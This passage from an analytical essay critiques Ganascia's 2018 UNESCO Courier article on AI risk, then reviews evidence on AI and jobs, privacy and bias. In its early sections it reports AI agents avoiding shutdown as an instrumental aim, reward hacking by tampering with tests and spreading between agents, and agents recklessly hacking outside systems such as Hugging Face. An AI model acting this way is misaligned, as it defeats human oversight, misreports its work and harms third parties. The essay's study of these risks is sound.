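Bostrom's second thesis creates a further difficulty. A machine with almost any goal will usually achieve less of it if someone turns it off. If the machine can plan, avoiding the off switch can therefore be a useful step, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

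Russell's solution is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. He imagines a robot deciding whether to book its owner into an expensive hotel. The robot thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with every value equally likely. It has three options:

- If it books at once, the average value is +10.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it proposes the booking and lets her switch it off, there is a 40 per cent chance that she will do so, worth 0, and a 60 per cent chance that she will approve, worth +30 on average. The expected value is 0.6 × 30 = +18.

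The robot calculates that leaving the owner in charge is its best option, as long as she knows what she wants. The advantage comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty about the booking's value. A robot that was sure the booking was worth +10 would gain nothing from letting her intervene, and would expect to lose if it thought she might press the switch by mistake.

The reply about correction is partly right, because people can aim to build machines that accept correction. But whether a machine does accept it depends on its design, and of two machines that lack a will, one may accept correction and the other may not. Ganascia himself told Visionary Marketing that it was "absolutely essential" for machines to remain under human control. That is good advice, but it implies that people have to secure that control.

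A different reply is that a really capable machine would understand what its makers meant. Today's language models do understand ordinary instructions far better than a simple optimiser would, which makes the cruder Midas mistakes less likely. But a machine could understand an intention and still not act on it, just as a student who knows what an exam is for can still cheat.

### How AI agents behaved in 2026

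Researchers now run experiments on this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure of a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. For example, it might tamper with the tests that a program is supposed to pass. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (November 2026), Sumer Vaid studied whether AI agents pick up reward hacking from one another. The study comprised 17 preregistered experiments (their plans were recorded before the results came in) with six leading models and about 20,000 agents.

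Vaid found that among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. The cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the others. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent cheating. This matters for the reply about correction, because a visible refusal is one of the simplest corrections.

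Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that the company's models had recklessly pursued their assigned tasks in real outside systems.

These cases don't show that machines have acquired a will, so they don't refute Ganascia's second premise. An agent that copies a successful cheat may only be reproducing a pattern that works, and a model that damages a stranger's computer in the course of its task is still pursuing the task it was assigned.

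His third premise is harder to assess because "objective" can mean either what people intended or the instruction or score they gave the machine. Under the first meaning, reward hacking is a clear counterexample. Under the second, the premise is compatible with everything Vaid found, but a machine that serves its objective won't necessarily do what people want. The argument sounds reassuring only because it is easy to confuse the second meaning with the first.

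Training can also produce aims that match neither meaning. Langosco, Koch and colleagues tested this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), using a video game where an agent earned its reward by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end, because it had learned to go right. Nobody had assigned that objective, though having it doesn't make the agent morally autonomous. Ganascia's premise therefore needs qualifying for trained systems, whether or not the inference he draws from it is sound.

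The evidence is strongest against that inference. It shows machines causing trouble, or learning to, without any sign of a will. It doesn't show that the trouble could grow into an existential threat, since cheating on a task and breaking into a computer fall far short of ending humanity.

### Ganascia's colleagues and critics

Ganascia's confidence was not unusual in 2018. In the same issue of The UNESCO Courier, Yoshua Bengio put AI's level of reasoning below a frog's. UNESCO's Tee Wee Ang and Dafna Feinholz were more guarded than Ganascia about the long run. They left AGI aside "for now" and reported no consensus on whether it was feasible. The issue also included a fear for humanity's survival that had nothing to do with science-fiction minds. Nineteen pages after Ganascia's verdict, Vasily Sychev's article on weapons mentions a 2015 open letter that warned of a possible "fatal outcome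 for humanity" from AI-based combat systems.

Bengio changed his view in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. That spring he signed the open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July he told a US Senate subcommittee that he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but that it might now come within a few years or decades. By the end of 2025, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), he was describing three kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, the concentration of power among strong ones, and the loss of control to rogue AIs. In May 2026, *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported Bengio's warning that machines with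 their own "preservation goals" could cause human extinction within ten years.

Bengio still agrees with Ganascia that how dangerous a machine is depends on its relation to goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Bengio co-wrote, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals in it. Ganascia is satisfied as long as a machine doesn't choose its own goals, but Bengio worries about any system that pursues goals, wherever they came from.

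Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, holds a view close to Ganascia's today. In an interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), he calls superintelligence a science-fiction term and complains that the name "artificial intelligence" was bound to cause hysteria. He is particularly scathing about Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel prizewinner who expects machines to improve exponentially by pooling what their many copies learn. Jordan finds no step of that argument credible. He may be right, but the objection from misspecified objectives doesn't depend on Hinton's argument.

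Cerf also asked Jordan about an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, an online platform for AI developers. Jordan blamed bad engineering. He said that OpenAI had let the agents do whatever they wanted and had encouraged them, and that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how bad things could get. This diagnosis is sensible, and it explains the incident without self-aware agents plotting against people. But a chemical plant can explode without having a will, so Jordan's comparison counts against step 4 of Ganascia's argument. It also makes safety depend on engineering discipline that, by his own account, OpenAI lacked, and he expects "other episodes".

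Evidence-based scepticism supports Ganascia's verdict better than his own argument does. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) checks each step in the usual reasoning about extinction, from an intelligence explosion to superintelligence to lethal misalignment, against the record of 2023 to 2025. This at least addresses how likely a catastrophe is. But the record ends before the incidents of 2026, and the safety of past systems is limited evidence about much more capable ones.

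Ganascia's position had not changed by October 2024, when he told Visionary Marketing that he strongly disagreed with the pause letter, that he had never seen a "non-human mind" in all his years of research, and that machines were not going to become autonomous. He compared computers to Blaise Pascal's calculating machine, which Pascal believed came closer to thought than anything animals do, yet showed no sign of a will. FMSH's *A.I. explained to humans* (2025), a notice for a talk he gave in Paris in March 2025, describes a book of his on whether machines will surpass us and how to anticipate the major risks they bring, but doesn't give his answers. The 2024 interview is the latest clear statement of his view on existential risk, and it predates the agent incidents of 2026.

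## How does it treat work, freedom and other ethical risks?

Ganascia lists three fears: that work will become scarce, that individuals will lose their autonomy, and that machines will overtake humanity. He offers a substantial argument only against the third. For the first two, he gives conclusions with almost no argument. He says that work is not disappearing, but neither the French nor the English version includes the examination he cites as evidence, which is *un examen de détail* ("a detailed examination") in Le Courrier de l'UNESCO and only an examination of "the reality" in the English.

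Ganascia is more confident about work than about freedom. He says without qualification that work is not disappearing, "quite the contrary", but he thinks freedom is safe only if people stay vigilant.

### Tasks, trades and total employment

Ganascia says that some trades may disappear but that work as a whole will not. These claims are consistent because a job is made up of many tasks, and an economy can lose one occupation while others grow.

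Suppose ten clerks spend 40 per cent of their time filling in forms, and software takes over that task. Six clerks can now do the work of ten. The office will still need all ten only if lower prices bring in about two-thirds more business. Otherwise, up to four of them have to look for other jobs and the occupation shrinks. Total employment falls only if no other employer hires them.

His optimism is harder to reconcile with his statement that machines exceed our faculties in most fields. If they do, he needs to explain why employers would keep paying people. Economists usually answer with comparative advantage, the idea that as long as machines are scarce, it makes sense to use them where their lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. That could preserve jobs, but wages could still fall, and Ganascia doesn't discuss wages. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $2, few employers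 will pay a person much more than that.

### What has happened to jobs

Total employment has held up so far in the United States, where most of the recent evidence comes from. In *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, Irwin (2026) reports that unemployment was 4.1 per cent in October 2026 and layoffs were near a historic low. Job openings rose by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services, both fields that seem especially vulnerable to AI. But these figures cover a single month, and the hiring rate did not change.

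Few firms report that AI has changed the size of their workforce. In a Census Bureau survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3 per cent of businesses said AI had increased their total employment over the previous six months, 2.0 per cent said it had reduced it, and 95.7 per cent reported no change. Tabarrok (2026) also reports in *AI and Employment* that only about 18 per cent of firms used AI for any business purpose, so most of those reporting no change weren't using it.

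The most striking figure on the other side is an estimate that the United States is missing 1.5 million white-collar jobs. It comes from *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, and its partners include Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*.

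The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present and compared it with the actual number of jobs. The trend predicts about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million. So the "missing" jobs are mostly ones that would have existed if the trend had continued, and choosing different years would change the shortfall. White-collar employment has also fallen outright, by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

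The researchers attribute the gap to people not being hired rather than to layoffs, and they don't attribute all of it to AI. Irwin and Brown (2026) explain in *1m+ missing jobs* that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. The decline began in April 2023, and that September only 3.7 per cent of firms told the Census Bureau that they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. AI can therefore hardly have caused much of the early decline, although it may well have contributed to the later part.

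Even taken at face value, the report doesn't contradict Ganascia's claim about work in general, since the rest of the economy gained far more jobs than white-collar work lost. It does raise a problem for his remark that work is "calling for new skills". People learn many of those skills in junior jobs, and in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average. The Burning Glass Institute describes the report as being about shrinking entry-level opportunities in office careers and new routes between jobs for those who can reach them.

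Payroll records show a similar pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found no widespread loss of jobs among millions of American workers up to June 2026. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to replace human tasks, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly assists people.

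The 19 per cent figure compares groups, so it isn't the share of young people whose jobs AI destroyed. The difference remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. It shrinks when they allow for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. They describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim to have measured what AI caused.

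A fall in hiring can raise unemployment even if job losses don't increase. If 1 per cent of workers lose their jobs each month and 25 per cent of the unemployed find one, unemployment settles at about 3.8 per cent. If only 20 per cent find one, it settles at about 4.8 per cent. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found this kind of change in American data. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations, especially among the young, because people in those occupations take longer to find new work.

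### Evidence of little effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no evidence that AI had harmed employment in the group where harm seemed most likely. They used a national household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026. Because unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, they compared these months with earlier summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who hadn't been to college.

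Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in 2026, and it didn't rise significantly relative to either comparison group. Fairlie and Wu then added people who wanted a job but weren't actively looking, whom official statistics leave out. Including them raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but it still wasn't significantly higher than in previous summers.

This conflicts less with the payroll study than it seems to, because the two measure different things. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from the programmers' payroll but isn't unemployed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, fits this explanation. Among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI, employment initially fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 per cent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. An average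 over all graduates could hide losses that large in a few subjects.

Results from Denmark come closest to what Ganascia described. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of chatbot use to official records and found effects of almost exactly zero on workers' earnings and hours, though workplaces that adopted chatbots reorganised tasks and created new AI-related roles. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) summarises their study alongside several that did find lower demand for work exposed to AI. A study of workers' pay and hours could miss people who were never hired.

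On this evidence, Ganascia was right that work would change and, at least up to late 2026, right about the total number of jobs. But he was wrong to treat that total as a full answer to the fear that work is becoming scarce. Someone starting a career in an occupation exposed to AI may have good reason for that fear, even in an economy that is adding jobs.

Ganascia could also have made his view of work conditional, as he did with freedom. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, proposed spending revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Sperling wants governments to make full employment a deliberate policy, whereas Ganascia writes as if no such policy will be needed.

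### Who has to be vigilant?

Ganascia says "we" must stay vigilant about private life but doesn't explain who "we" are. He could mean individuals checking their phone settings, citizens demanding laws, or regulators inspecting companies. He also doesn't say who intrudes on private life, although companies and governments collect the data. He lists security among the things people fear losing, but responds only to the fears about autonomy and freedom.

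Ganascia's only advice in the article is to be vigilant. He returned to digital ethics in a 2022 book, *Servitudes virtuelles* ("Virtual servitudes").

If Ganascia meant individual vigilance, it won't achieve much. In the same issue of The UNESCO Courier, Tee Wee Ang and Dafna Feinholz, who worked on ethics at UNESCO, point out that people willingly give personal information to social networks without understanding who might use it or how. Companies can then use it to target political messages and products, and a state could use it to control its population. Ang and Feinholz also ask whether a system that keeps offering people options based on their past preferences might narrow their choices. This could happen without any intrusion in the ordinary sense, since the user may welcome every recommendation.

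People also can't guard information that a machine infers. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, a philosopher at the University of Montreal, describes a program that two Stanford researchers built in 2017 to guess from a photograph whether somebody is gay. They built it as a warning. Dilhac objects that such a program would stigmatise people and violate their right not to disclose their sexual orientation. Even a reasonably careful person, who has told nobody and posted only a portrait, could be exposed this way.

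Dilhac gives the program's margin of error as 20 per cent. If it errs at that rate for everyone, and 50 people in a group of 1,000 are gay, it would correctly label 40 of them as gay and wrongly label 190 of the other 950, so only about one in six of the people it labelled gay would be gay. The same arithmetic applies to the programs Dilhac worries about most, which claim to detect "terrorist behaviour" or "criminal character" from faces. Terrorists are far rarer, so nearly everyone such a program flagged would be innocent.

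Yoshua Bengio suggests specific remedies. He describes a cycle in which AI helps large companies win customers, the customers supply more data, and the data improves the AI. The profits also let those companies hire the best researchers. Bengio considers this concentration of power bad for democracy as well as for competition. He recommends regulating advertising and using anti-monopoly laws, as American courts did against Standard Oil. He also thinks that services like those of Google and Facebook could be public. Readers may doubt that last idea, particularly if they fear intrusion by the state, but a government could carry out all of these proposals, unlike the advice to "remain vigilant".

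### Harms that don't fall on everyone

Ganascia celebrates AI's achievements in recognizing faces and diagnosing melanomas. Moustapha Cissé, a Senegalese researcher then at Facebook, says that facial recognition works better on European faces than on African ones, and that systems for identifying skin cancer give better results for white patients than for black patients. A system can beat doctors on average and still fail one group, especially if the test included few people from that group.

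Ang and Feinholz explain that a system that learns from data can pick up this kind of bias from prejudices in the data, and they conclude that people have to intervene directly. They also ask whose ethics a machine would follow if somebody managed to program it to be ethical. Private companies develop most AI, and their values may differ from society's.

Cissé also complains that researchers concentrate on "white people's problems" such as driverless cars, while people in much of Africa, Asia and South America lack far simpler technology. He and friends have taught AI at summer schools in Africa. None of Ganascia's three risks covers exclusion from AI's benefits, because all three arise where AI is already in use.

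Ganascia had only three pages, and his article opened an issue in which others would discuss ethics at length. That is a good excuse for his short answers but a weaker one for what his list of risks leaves out. He writes that the risks "fall into three categories", which implies that the list is complete, and a fourth category would have taken one line. He refers readers to a later article for robot soldiers but to none for privacy or discrimination. Ignorance can't explain the omissions either, since his biographical note includes computational ethics and computer ethics among his research interests.

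More likely, Ganascia left out discrimination and unequal access because he was answering popular fears rather than surveying harms. Those fears concern people in general (our work, our freedom, our survival), while discrimination and unequal access affect some people much more than others. His list suits an article about myths, but as a guide to the ethics of AI in 2018, it left out problems that his fellow contributors could already document.

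### UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. It is a non-binding text that sets out values, principles and policies for governments to follow. Ganascia's article has no documented influence on it. UNESCO's advisory commission on the ethics of science had already published a report on robots in November 2017, with human responsibility as a recurring theme. Audrey Azoulay, UNESCO's director-general, also called for shared ethical principles in the same issue of the *Courier* as Ganascia's article.

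The Recommendation covers Ganascia's first two risks and sets out what governments should do about both. On work, it asks them to assess the effects on labour markets, support retraining and arrange a fair transition for workers at risk. On privacy, it calls for data protection throughout the life of a system and opposes using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their general behaviour. It also covers discrimination, gender, unequal access between countries, abuse of market power and damage to the environment, none of which Ganascia mentions.

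Ganascia and the Recommendation agree most closely about responsibility. Ganascia holds that machines only serve objectives that people give them. The Recommendation keeps final responsibility with people and organisations, and it advises against giving AI systems legal personality, which would allow a company to blame its machine. But Ganascia presents human control as a fact about machines, while under the Recommendation, governments should secure it through oversight, audits and ways for injured people to seek redress.
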